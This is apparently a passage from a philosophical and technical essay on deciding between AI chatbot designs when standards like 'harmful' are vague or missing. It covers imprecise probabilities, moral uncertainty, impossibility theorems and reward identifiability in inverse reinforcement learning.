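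### The same structure in beliefs and preferences

Imprecise probabilities represent someone's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The best-known example, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

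Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Maximin, which picks the bet with the highest worst-case chance of winning, fits both. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

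The mathematics is the same as for the three designs, with probability functions in place of standards, but the meaning is different. The urn contains a definite number of blue marbles, which anybody could count. The set of probabilities represents what the evidence leaves open, and more evidence will often shrink it, whereas reading another 100,000 of a chatbot's answers would not remove either meaning of "harmful". Some uses of imprecise probability come closer to a missing standard. For example, the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished between beliefs that a person has trouble identifying by introspection and beliefs that would be indeterminate even to perfect introspection.

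Incomplete preferences can also have this structure. A patient who cannot rank two treatments may have several utility functions, each assigning a number to every treatment, and prefer one treatment to another only when all the functions rank it higher. Wang's ensemble of reward models for allocating livers works this way, and someone who believes in parity could use the same approach. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, attributes imprecise probabilities to a lack of information and some imprecise utilities to a lack of experience, which reflection cannot replace. The patient might therefore find out what they prefer by trying a treatment.

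They may also decide without anyone else having to agree. A developer cannot do this with a public word like "safe". The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness notes that a speaker cannot make "child" mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. The speaker can announce that they will use it that way for some purpose, but that departs from ordinary usage.

A system that assumes preferences are complete will misread people whose preferences are not. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options they find incomparable will look irrational to a machine learning from them, because they may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes, so a person with no settled preference could lose some of the robot's deference without having made any mistake.

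### Whether language models notice an open question

An AI agent following any of these rules would have to notice when its information leaves a question open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this ability in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They gave the models people's preferences and asked questions, some of which those preferences did not settle. On those questions, only a reply that the answer could not be determined counted as correct.

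In one task, the models were given a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. Suppose someone likes pizza best, then sushi, burgers and salad. They should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and salad, because they like pizza more than sushi and burgers more than salad. But the ranking doesn't determine whether they prefer pizza and salad to sushi and burgers. If the dishes are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 to them, pizza and salad win by 11 to 5. If the dishes are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, pizza and salad lose by 11 to 17. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking, just as both meanings of "harmful" fit the regulator's rule.

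Hosseini and colleagues ran this task with three kinds of ranking, which made twelve combinations of model and ranking. On determined questions, the models were right every time in eleven combinations and 85% of the time in the other. On undetermined questions, accuracy never exceeded 20%. In every combination, the models chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item at least 80% of the time, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had more than twenty. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption, and giving them credit when they did raised accuracy by at most 17 percentage points. Rewriting the rankings as a story about somebody choosing a meal made almost no difference for the two models the researchers retested.

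When the models could write programs, they no longer made errors on long determined lists. They still got every undetermined bundle comparison wrong because they wrote their assumption into the code.

In another task, the models had to work out whether a person preferred one item to another from a list of 150 pairwise comparisons among 100 items. The determined questions required a chain of nine steps. Hosseini and colleagues asked some questions with no list of answers and others as multiple choice, with "not enough information" as an option. The models answered correctly this often:

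| Model | Determined, open answer | Undetermined, open answer | Determined, multiple choice | Undetermined, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b did very well on undetermined questions but poorly on determined ones. They stopped searching early and declared most pairs incomparable, so they were often right for a bad reason. Claude did the opposite with open answers, but shifted towards "not enough information" when that was offered as an option. Only Gemini with multiple choice reliably distinguished the two kinds of question.

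The researchers also set problems with no solution, such as matching two groups of people so that no two people who aren't matched would both be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. The models could choose from candidate matchings or allocations, or answer "none of the above". When "none of the above" was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it in 61% of cases and Claude in 3%. In these problems the standard is definite but nothing meets it, which is a different problem from a standard that leaves the verdict open.

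Newer models may do better on all of this. The study also does not test whether a model can distinguish between an existing preference that the prompt omits and one that nobody has formed. It does show how a model can silently settle an open question. Developers who can list the admissible standards would do better to score the options on each one with ordinary code than to rely on the model to detect a disagreement.

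### Where the admissible set ends

Supervaluationism replaces one sharp boundary with a set of them, and critics ask where the set ends. The word "admissible" seems to be vague too. If it is hard to believe that a missed emergency is worth exactly 200 needless appointments, it is no easier to believe that 300 is an admissible rate and 301 is not.

Fine accepts that one can keep a set of candidate sets of readings, then a set of those, and so on, with no natural place to stop, though we have no clear intuitions beyond two or three levels. This doesn't affect the logic, because "Either it is safe or it is not" is true on every complete reading, whichever readings are admissible. The encyclopedia's entry on imprecise probabilities gives a more practical reply to the same worry about sets of probabilities, which is to make a model only as complicated as its use requires. A model of the tides,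 for example, has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus.

The practical reply works well for a regulator. Suppose everyone accepts rates from 100 to 300 and people disagree about rates from 300 to 340. The update that prevented 700 needless appointments is better at any rate below 350, so the dispute does not affect the result. If it had prevented 640, it would be better only at rates below 320, and it would be unclear whether it was determinately better. The dispute therefore matters only for options whose result changes within the disputed range, and a regulator can find those by comparing the results from a wider and a narrower set of rates.

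Fine has since given up the 1975 theory for a deeper reason. According to the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, Fine now holds that no case is borderline by itself. Someone who judges a long line of chatbots, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, must suspend judgement somewhere along it, but they need not do so about any particular chatbot. If this is right, it was a mistake to call the chatbot at 2% and 9% borderline in isolation. The rules for choosing between designs are less vulnerable to this objection, because they need only a list of standards that people are prepared to accept.

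### When the rules permit too much

A regulator who applies maximality to the three designs cannot rule out any of them. The problem gets worse with more standards. If two designs' scores were independent across standards, one design would beat the other on every standard half the time with two standards, but only about once in 500 with ten. Real standards overlap a great deal, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but adding a standard can never help one design beat another on all of them.

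Critics of imprecise probabilities call this result paralysis. Defenders reply that the theory was meant to represent options nobody can rank. That is a fair answer about what people should believe, but the clinics still have to choose something to install. Levi's solution was to apply a further test to the options that pass E-admissibility, such as how bad their worst result could be. If only the two standards are admissible, A and B tie with a worst score of 0. If mixtures of the standards are admissible too, C also passes and wins because its worst score is higher. Alternatively, the rules could be used only to shorten the list, and the people affected could choose from the options that remain.

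A more serious difficulty is that whoever draws up the set of admissible readings gains the power to decide. If a company may sell only chatbots that are determinately safe, an opponent can block a sale by getting one more reading of "harmful" accepted, such as "causes the patient distress". If the regulator may recall only chatbots that are determinately unsafe, the company can prevent a recall by getting a lenient reading accepted. The law should therefore specify what happens to borderline systems before anyone argues about which readings are admissible, because otherwise each side will argue for the set that suits it.

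### Sequences of permitted choices

A regulator can end up with a worse design through a series of permitted switches, just as two updates left the chatbot worse than the original. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit a regulator who starts with C to switch to A, because A is better on standard 1. They also permit a switch from A to a new design that scores 5 on both standards, because it is better than A on standard 2. Yet C is better than the new design on both standards.

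Under maximin they would never have left C, but maximin gives bad results in other cases. The philosopher Adam Elga described a pair of bets on a coin of unknown bias, and the same problem can arise with standards. If one update gains 15 points on standard 1 and loses 10 on standard 2, and the next does the reverse, together they gain 5 points on each standard. A regulator who judges each update by its worst score rejects both and misses an improvement that nobody would dispute. The other two rules at least permit accepting both, but they also permit rejecting both.

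Elga concluded that rational people must have precise probabilities, because no rule for imprecise ones could forbid refusing both bets. According to the encyclopedia's entry on imprecise probabilities, other philosophers found a rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule that permits refusing both bets is acceptable. They add that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that there are no incommensurable goods, which seems far too strong a conclusion to draw from two bets.

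In practice, regulators can avoid most of the trouble by keeping records of the results they have passed up and refusing any result that is worse than one of those on every standard. Someone who had given up C could not then accept the design that scores 5 and 5, and someone who had rejected the first of Elga's updates would have to accept the second. This makes what a regulator may do depend on their past decisions, so two regulators with the same chatbot and the same standards might have different options. That seems reasonable, since courts and agencies already have to take account of their earlier rulings. The rule cannot help if nobody foresaw the second update, but in that case the regulator who rejected the first made no mistake given what they knew.

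## What a probability over standards would measure

Maximality, E-admissibility and maximin give no standard more weight than any other. Someone who gave standard 1 a weight of 0.6 and standard 2 a weight of 0.4 could simply average. Design A (10 and 0) and design C (6 on both) would then tie at 6, ahead of design B (0 and 10) at 4, so the slightest change in the 0.6 would decide between A and C. What could change it depends on what the number measures, and there are at least four possibilities:

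- A credence is the regulator's confidence that standard 1 is the correct one. Drafting notes or a good argument could change it.
- A share is the proportion of people who hold standard 1. It changes when people change their minds, or when the regulator asks different people.
- A degree is how far "safe", as people use the word, fits standard 1. It changes only if usage changes or somebody describes present usage better.
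- An agreed weight is what the supporters of the two standards settled on as a compromise. Only a new agreement changes it.

Under the full-knowledge test, the credence would go to 0 or 1 if one of the standards is correct. The other three numbers could all stay at 0.6. So anyone who hopes more information will turn a probability over standards into a verdict must mean a credence and assume that one standard is correct.

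### Credence in a correct standard

Epistemicism holds that there is a fact about whether a vague word applies in a borderline case, so a credence can be about that fact. Timothy Williamson defended this view in his 1994 book *Vagueness*, partly with an argument from logic. Suppose someone says that "this answer is harmful" is neither true nor false in a borderline case. The sentence is true if the answer is harmful and false if it is not. So the person must deny both that the answer is harmful and that it is not harmful, which is a contradiction.

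Williamson then has to explain why nobody can find the boundary, and his answer is that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone who looks round a full stadium can know that it holds more than 10,000 people, but not that it holds exactly 20,000, because they would have made the same guess if it held 20,001. Similarly, the meaning of "harmful" depends on how a whole community uses the word, and slightly different usage would have moved the boundary slightly. Someone who guessed the boundary correctly would probably have made the same guess if it had moved, so they would not know where it is.

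This explains our ignorance well if there is a boundary, but it does much less to show how loose and conflicting usage could determine one boundary rather than a neighbouring one. It also has the odd result that a regulator could have a credence of 0.6 about a matter of fact, and no obtainable evidence would ever raise it to 1. Because epistemicism is about vague words, it gives no reason to expect a correct answer when two clauses of a policy conflict, or when nobody set a standard.

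MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, work out what to do with credences in moral theories. They recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(a) = P(T₁) × CW₁(a) + P(T₂) × CW₂(a) + …

P(T₁) is the credence in theory 1, and CW₁(a) is how strongly that theory favours option a. With standards in place of theories and equal credences, C wins by 6 to 5, although it is best on neither standard. In one of the book's examples, which has the same structure, Susan thinks it as likely as not that a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally, and has to choose between three options. Two are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and the third is slightly wrong on both. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the third, even though Susan is certain it is wrong.

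Some argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other uncertainty. Someone who has never worked out the 1,000th digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7, even though the digit isn't a matter of chance. Similarly, suppose Sophie thinks it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

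Both arguments assume that one of the standards is correct. If so, C is a sensible hedge, because it falls 4 points short of the best design whichever standard that is, while A and B each risk falling 10 points short. If neither is correct, there is no such loss to hedge against. C may still be a good choice, but for a different reason, such as fairness to the people who hold each standard.

A simpler approach is to act on whichever standard is most likely to be correct. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls "just picking" an objective the standard approach in AI and rejects it because it ignores how much is at stake. It also violates dominance, because it can permit an option that is no better on the chosen standard and worse on another. MacAskill and colleagues also object that the choice depends on how theories are counted. In the chatbot example, someone who gives "dangerous" a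 probability of 0.6 and "departs from guidelines" 0.4 would act on "dangerous". If they then notice that "dangerous" covers two slightly different definitions, at 0.3 each, they have to switch to the guidelines, though they have learned nothing about which answers harm patients.

### When the scales do not match

Like maximin, averaging requires a point on one standard to be worth a point on the other. MacAskill and colleagues call this unit-comparability and assume it when they defend the formula. Tripling every score on standard 1 preserves its ranking of the designs and the relative gaps between them, but at equal weights A now averages 15, C 12 and B 5, so A wins. C wins only if the multiplier is between 2/3 and 1.5, and the probability that each standard is correct does not determine the multiplier.

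This hardly matters when a compromise is almost as good as the best option on each standard. In another of the book's examples, Rebecca is torn between a theory of the good life based on pleasure and one based on self-realisation. A middle path would mean giving up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation, and the book concludes that she should take it. Similarly, if C scored 9.9 on both standards, it would win with any multiplier from about 1/99 to 99. A regulator could then choose C without a common scale, but could not do so if C scored 6 on both.

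MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and that theories can be put on one scale in a principled way even when such comparisons are not. The best-known method gives each theory's scores the same variance across the options, which would undo the tripling. But the choice can then depend on designs that nobody wants. Suppose we add a fourth design that scores −20 on standard 1 and 0 on standard 2, which makes it plainly worse than A. Scores on standard 1 now vary much more, so the method shrinks them to compensate and picks B instead of C.

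### Shares and agreed weights

People who design AI systems sometimes treat the share of people who endorse an ethical theory as the credence in that theory, as *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) does. The two can be very different. Suppose that one of two standards is correct, that both seemed equally likely at first, and that 1,000 people judge independently, each with a 51% chance of being right. If they split 600 to 400, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the majority's standard, a credence of over 99.9% rather than 60%. Real people influence one another, so the true figure would be less extreme, but there is no reason to expect it to equal the share.

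Averaging scores by the share of people who hold each standard is a voting rule. It gives everyone the same influence, which may be a good reason to use it, but a majority vote also does this and can give a different result. If 55% of people hold standard 1, C has the highest average, at 6 against 5.5 for A, but 55% would vote for A over either of the others.

Szabo and Modgil also let a theory's weight vary from one action to another. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin that many people may need later. The robot is bad at predicting how long the shortage will last, so they give utilitarianism less weight when scoring the insulin room. They prove that such adjustments can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires an option to win if every theory ranks it higher. For instance, two theories score the insulin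 room 1 and 4 and the patient's room 0 and 3, but with the adjusted weights the patient's room wins by 2.61 to 2.2.

They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think it is necessarily a fault. It does look like a fault if the weights are credences, because the probability that a theory is correct cannot depend on which room the robot is looking at. In those figures, the first theory has a weight of 0.6 for one room and 0.13 for the other. The robot's poor foresight is a reason to doubt its forecast about the insulin, so the adjustment should be made to that forecast.

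Agreement can justify a weight even if there is no correct answer. In the terms of *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, this justification is political rather than theoretical. If two camps agree to weight their standards equally and install the design with the highest average score, C is what they agreed to, and it doesn't matter that neither camp thinks it is best. This is probably the best defence of averaging when no standard is correct. But the camps would also have to agree on the scores, since otherwise the supporters of standard 1 could get A installed by tripling their scores. The agreement also gives people who had no part in it no reason to accept the result.

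### Degrees of truth without ignorance

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington argues in *Vagueness by degrees* (1997) that degrees of truth can follow the rules of probability without measuring anybody's ignorance. She calls these degrees "verities" and defines them as closeness to clear truth.

Fine's blob of colour shows why the rules of probability are attractive. Suppose "it is pink", "it is red" and "it is small" each have a degree of 0.5. A theory that calculates the degree of a combined sentence from the degrees of its parts alone, for example by taking the lower one, misses Fine's penumbral connections, because it has to give "pink and small" and "pink and red" the same degree. Edgington's rule has the same form as the one for probabilities:

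v(A and B) = v(A) × v(B given A)

If we suppose that the blob is pink, the degree of "it is red" drops to 0, so "pink and red" gets 0. The same supposition doesn't change the degree of "it is small", so "pink and small" gets 0.25.

The same rules explain what goes wrong in arguments about heaps. In a valid argument, the amount by which the conclusion falls short of 1 cannot exceed the sum of the premises' shortfalls. If an argument has 1,000 premises, each true to degree 0.999, their shortfalls of 0.001 can add up to 1, so the argument can lead from a clear truth to a clear falsehood even though every step seems fine.

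None of this depends on what anyone knows, since a person who could see the blob perfectly would still assign 0.5 to "it is pink". But Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not say where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They propose deriving verities from how our concepts relate to one another. *Verities and truth-values* disputes Edgington's suggestion that verities and ordinary true-or-false semantics are compatible descriptions of the same thing.

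Another way to get degrees is to count admissible readings. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, defines the degree of a sentence as the proportion of readings on which it is true, and proportions follow the rules of probability. But the result depends on how we count the readings. The update was better than the current chatbot at rates below 250 needless appointments per missed emergency, and the admissible rates run from 100 to 300. If we spread the weight evenly over that range, "the update is better" is true to degree 0.75. If we instead express the same rates as missed emergencies per needless appointment, from 1/300 to 1/100, and spread the weight evenly over those, the degree is 0.90. It is hard to see what evidence about the chatbot, or about how people use "better", would favour one figure over the other.

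### Decisions when nothing is left to find out

Even with an uncontroversial degree of 0.5, it would be unclear whether to average with it. Williams examines this through someone called Alpha, who cares only about what happens to Alpha and is about to enter a machine. A person called Omega will come out. A broker offers an investment that would make Omega rich but would cost Alpha a farewell party. In one version, there is a 50% chance that the machine destroys Alpha and produces somebody else. In the other, it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, so there is nothing more to find out. The payoffs are the same in both:

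| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha | Average at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 | −40 |

In the version with chances, Alpha should invest, because 0 is better than −40. In the indeterminate version, Williams in effect applies E-admissibility instead of averaging. Investing is best on one reading and rejecting is best on the other, so Alpha may do either. Williams adds that Alpha should choose arbitrarily, with chances that match the proportion of readings on which each option is best. A degree of 0.5 is then the chance of acting on a reading rather than a weight in an average.

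This rules out design C, because Williams thinks it would be "utterly ad hoc" to add mixtures when the set of readings comes from indeterminacy. Williams calls the result an "anti-compromise stance". So the regulator should choose C if 0.5 is a credence, but may choose only one of the other two designs if it is a degree.

Alpha's first choice constrains later ones. Suppose Alpha invests and the broker then offers half the money back to cancel the deal. The offer looks good on the reading where Omega is someone else. But if Alpha accepted it, Alpha would have a worse party than if Alpha had refused to invest, and Omega would still get nothing. Williams therefore requires Alpha to drop any reading on which the earlier choice was not the best one. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* denies that any rules of rationality essentially link one time to another, and proposes alternatives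 to Williams's theory.

More strangely, Alpha may choose arbitrarily but may not toss a coin to decide, even for a small payment. On the reading where Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100, while tossing the coin for a payment of 1 is worth 56. On the other reading, rejecting is worth −90 and tossing is worth −94. Each reading therefore makes another option better than the coin, even though an arbitrary choice leads to the same outcomes with the same chances. Williams calls this "both intriguing and puzzling" but accepts it, whereas Chang would allow the coin.

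In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams extends the theory to choices between conflicting values and argues that it predicts the features Chang finds in them. If he is right, the theory also covers a regulator who has to trade lives against fairness. But arbitrary choice suits a person deciding about their own future much better than it suits a regulator. A company that lost its licence because the regulator happened to act on standard 2 would have a fair complaint. An agreed weight would at least give the company a reason for the decision, whereas holding the regulator to standard 2 in later cases would only make the verdicts consistent.

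### Impossibility results as lower bounds

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for uncertain objectives from results in population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, leads through four worlds and back to the start:

1. In World 1, everyone is equally and extremely happy.
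2. World 2 makes those people slightly happier and adds a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so World 2 is at least as good as World 1.
3. World 3 has as many people as World 2, all at one level just above that of the people added. Because it is equal, it is at least as good as World 2.
4. World 4 has the same number of people, each slightly happier, so it is better than World 3. But their lives are still barely worth living, so World 1 is at least as good as World 4.

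The first three comparisons imply that World 4 is better than World 1, and the last implies that it is not, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley asks what happens if the ranking is uncertain, and proves one result for each of two ways to represent that uncertainty.

A partial order can leave some pairs of worlds undecided. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two of the four comparisons undecided. If it left only the last one undecided, the other three would put World 4 above World 1, which would decide the last one.

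The alternative is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 1/4 or more. For a circle of n comparisons, the bound is 1/n.

Eckersley describes this as a minimum amount of uncertainty, but a ranking that dropped the principle about equality would also meet the bound, with a probability of 1 of violating that principle and 0 of violating the others. The theorem therefore limits how close people can come to keeping all four principles, without requiring anyone to be uncertain.

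The proof also holds whatever the probabilities measure. If they are credences, at least one principle is false and we may not know which. If they are shares of people, and everyone has a complete ranking, at least a quarter of people must reject the same principle. Eckersley says that the distribution could represent doubt about "some ultimately correct total ordering", and offers the partial order for cases where people are torn between aims that cannot be traded off. The standard is unknown in the first case and missing in the second, and the mathematics works equally well for both.

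Eckersley wants AI systems in high-stakes uses to have uncertain objectives and, where possible, to ask a person when no option is clearly the most likely to be best. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others, except those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The off-switch calculation gives this some support, but only while the agent has something to learn from people. The gaps in a partial order would remain however much the agent learned, so it would need another reason to ask people.

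### Whether harm has a true label

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that nobody can ever specify harm completely. Let O be the true label of each case, harmful or not, and let I be the information in a system's specification. H(O) measures how unpredictable the label is, and I(O; I) measures how much the specification reveals about it. According to the theorem, whenever the definition of harm lies outside the specification,

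I(O; I) < H(O)

A standard can be external to a system and still be fully captured by the specification, so Young is wrong to infer from O being external that it must contain information the specification lacks. Suppose a regulator counts an answer as harmful only if it recommends isotretinoin to a pregnant patient. The rule is external to the chatbot, but the developers can copy it word for word into the specification, which then determines every label. Information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) is no greater than H(O). To get the strict inequality, I(O; I) < H(O), Young has to assume that every specification leaves something out, which is what the theorem was meant to prove.

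The theorem also assumes that each case has a true label, but Young proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree, which is a different quantity. If half the cases are harmful and everyone agrees on which ones, H(O) is 1 bit and there is no disagreement. If every case is harmful but 24% of raters get each one wrong, the disagreement is about 0.8 bits and H(O) is 0. In effect, Young treats the share of raters who choose each label as uncertainty about the true label.

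One of Young's examples raises a further doubt. A triage system has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and Young says the harms may be incomparable. If so, there may be no true label that the specification fails to capture. Young's practical advice to build systems that can operate safely when their specifications have gaps is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem.

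### Not knowing whether any standard is correct

Regulators will often be unsure whether they are missing a fact or whether there is no fact to find. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* calls this metanormative uncertainty. It includes doubt about whether a correct answer exists, whether there is only one, and whether anyone could know it.

Suppose a regulator gives a probability of 0.3 to standard 1 being correct, 0.2 to standard 2, and 0.5 to neither. Even if no standard is correct, the people affected may have a claim to be asked which design is installed, so the choice could still matter. Ignoring the 0.5 and rescaling the other probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 would assume that it doesn't.

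Suppose that if some standard is correct, installing design C immediately is worth 6 and consulting a panel first is worth 5 because of the delay. If no standard is correct, installing it immediately is worth 0, because that imposes a choice on people without asking them, and consulting them is worth 6. If p is the probability that no standard is correct, the expected value is 6 − 6p for installing immediately and 5 + p for consulting. Consulting is therefore better whenever p is above 1/7. At p = 0.5, its expected value is 5.5, compared with 3 for installing immediately.

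The values are invented, and weighing safety against having a say raises the problem of scales again. But the calculation shows a legitimate use of probability when a standard may be missing. The 0.5 is an ordinary credence that no correct standard exists, and the regulator does not have to pretend that standard 1 has a 60% chance of being correct. Finding the drafting notes could bring that credence close to 0, and it should rise if fair discussions kept ending in different verdicts.

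## Whether choices and ratings reveal a single standard

A regulator without drafting notes can still look for evidence of a standard in what people do, how they rate examples, and what they conclude after discussing them. Suppose the clinics have ten years of recorded calls in which nurses gave patients the kind of advice the chatbot now gives. If the nurses shared a standard of harm, their decisions should reflect it, and a system could try to recover it from the recordings. Inferring the reward function behind people's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and assistance games depend on it.

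### Rational and anti-rational agents

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of the differences between them are harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best action unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a much worse ambiguity. What somebody does depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees neither directly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner, p. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. A pair of planner and reward function explains the behaviour if

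p(R) = π

Suppose a nurse can give a patient with chest pain a same-day appointment, worth 5, or tell them to wait, worth −5. A nurse who always picks the highest value gives the appointment. If we swap the two values and suppose that the nurse always picks the lowest, the nurse still gives the appointment. This works for any planner. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then

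(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

In every situation, a fully rational nurse who wants patients to get well acts exactly like a fully anti-rational nurse who wants them to get worse, so we cannot tell them apart by recording more calls.

Other odd explanations also fit the recordings. The nurse may want nothing and follow the policy mechanically. Or the nurse may get one point for whatever they do, which would make every recorded decision perfect, including the mistakes.

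Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Going from (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. The odd explanations are among the shortest, because each needs hardly anything beyond the policy itself. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, since it has to include how biased the nurse is in each type of decision.

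That last step is a conjecture, and the other results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew the true explanation.

In Bayesian terms, both explanations predict the recordings perfectly, so the recordings never change the odds between them. A machine that starts by assigning million-to-one odds in favor of the rational explanation will still assign those odds after ten years of calls. It needs an assumption about wants or planning that observation alone cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

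The assumption is uncontroversial for the anti-rational nurse, because nobody believes that nurses are trying to harm patients and failing. More ordinary cases are harder to interpret. A nurse who tells patients with mild chest pain to wait may think it important to avoid needless appointments, may underestimate the risk, or may be tired. These explanations are all plausible, and they imply different standards.

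*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that if a bias distorts a user's choices in a fixed way, a biased user in one environment can be permanently indistinguishable from an unbiased user in another. Confirmation bias is easier to detect because it depends on what the user currently believes. In the paper's model, a period in which the user's actions earn no reward is enough to reveal it.

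Another approach is to assume that people make only certain kinds of mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. An observer who assumed this would favour the tired nurse over the anti-rational one. But the observer could not choose between the tired nurse and the nurse who wants to avoid needless appointments without also knowing how tired the nurse was.

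### Assumptions that narrow the set

Most researchers fix the planner in advance and ask how much ambiguity remains. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = e^(βU(A)) / (e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(B)))

U is the value of an option, and β is how reliably a person picks the better one. If β is 1, a person chooses an option that is one point better 73% of the time, and one that is two points better 88% of the time. We can therefore infer how much better they think an option is from how often they choose it. Someone who never made mistakes would choose the better option every time, so we could learn only how they rank the options.

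With this assumption, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what unlimited observation of one person's behaviour would leave open. Two kinds of change to the reward function make no difference to the behaviour. (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result for this model and for a related one called maximal causal entropy. People who always choose optimally reveal less, because their behaviour stays the same under any change to the reward function that leaves the same actions optimal.)

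The first is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state s of the world, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Over a whole course of events, the additions cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every course of events that starts from the same state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

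The second kind of change, which can cause trouble, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a nurse can refer a patient for tests, which find a serious illness half the time. One standard gives 10 points for finding an illness and 0 for a clear result, and another gives 5 points for either. Under both, a referral is worth 5 on average. If treating the patient immediately is worth 7, a nurse following either standard would do that instead.

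If the clinics install the system in a town where the tests find an illness 90% of the time, the first standard values a referral at 9 and the second still values it at 5, so they recommend different actions. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data leave this ambiguity open, they put essentially no limit on the values the learned reward function can assign to actions whose results have different probabilities in the new setting. The proof requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out, because the ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the situation and the action.

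The same ambiguity would have done no harm if the system had stayed in the first town. Skalse and colleagues use the term "ambiguity tolerance" of an application for whether the remaining reward functions agree about the decisions the system will actually face. Knowing this is more useful to a developer than knowing whether the data identify one reward function exactly.

Observing people in several settings narrows the set of standards that could explain their choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, if people choose with a known amount of randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that developers can easily check to see whether this works. Amin and Singh (2016),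 in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner that can design the environments needs only a small number of experiments. In the referral example, watching nurses in the second town would be enough if the nurses in both towns hold the same standard.

These results also assume that the observer knows what the nurses believe about the tests. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews their work alongside that in machine learning. An observer who sees how often people choose each action can infer only how the actions differ in total value to them. That value combines what people want, what they expect to happen and how patient they are. Researchers can infer people's beliefs when the goal is obvious, as when a player serves to win a game, but a nurse's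 goal and beliefs are both in doubt.

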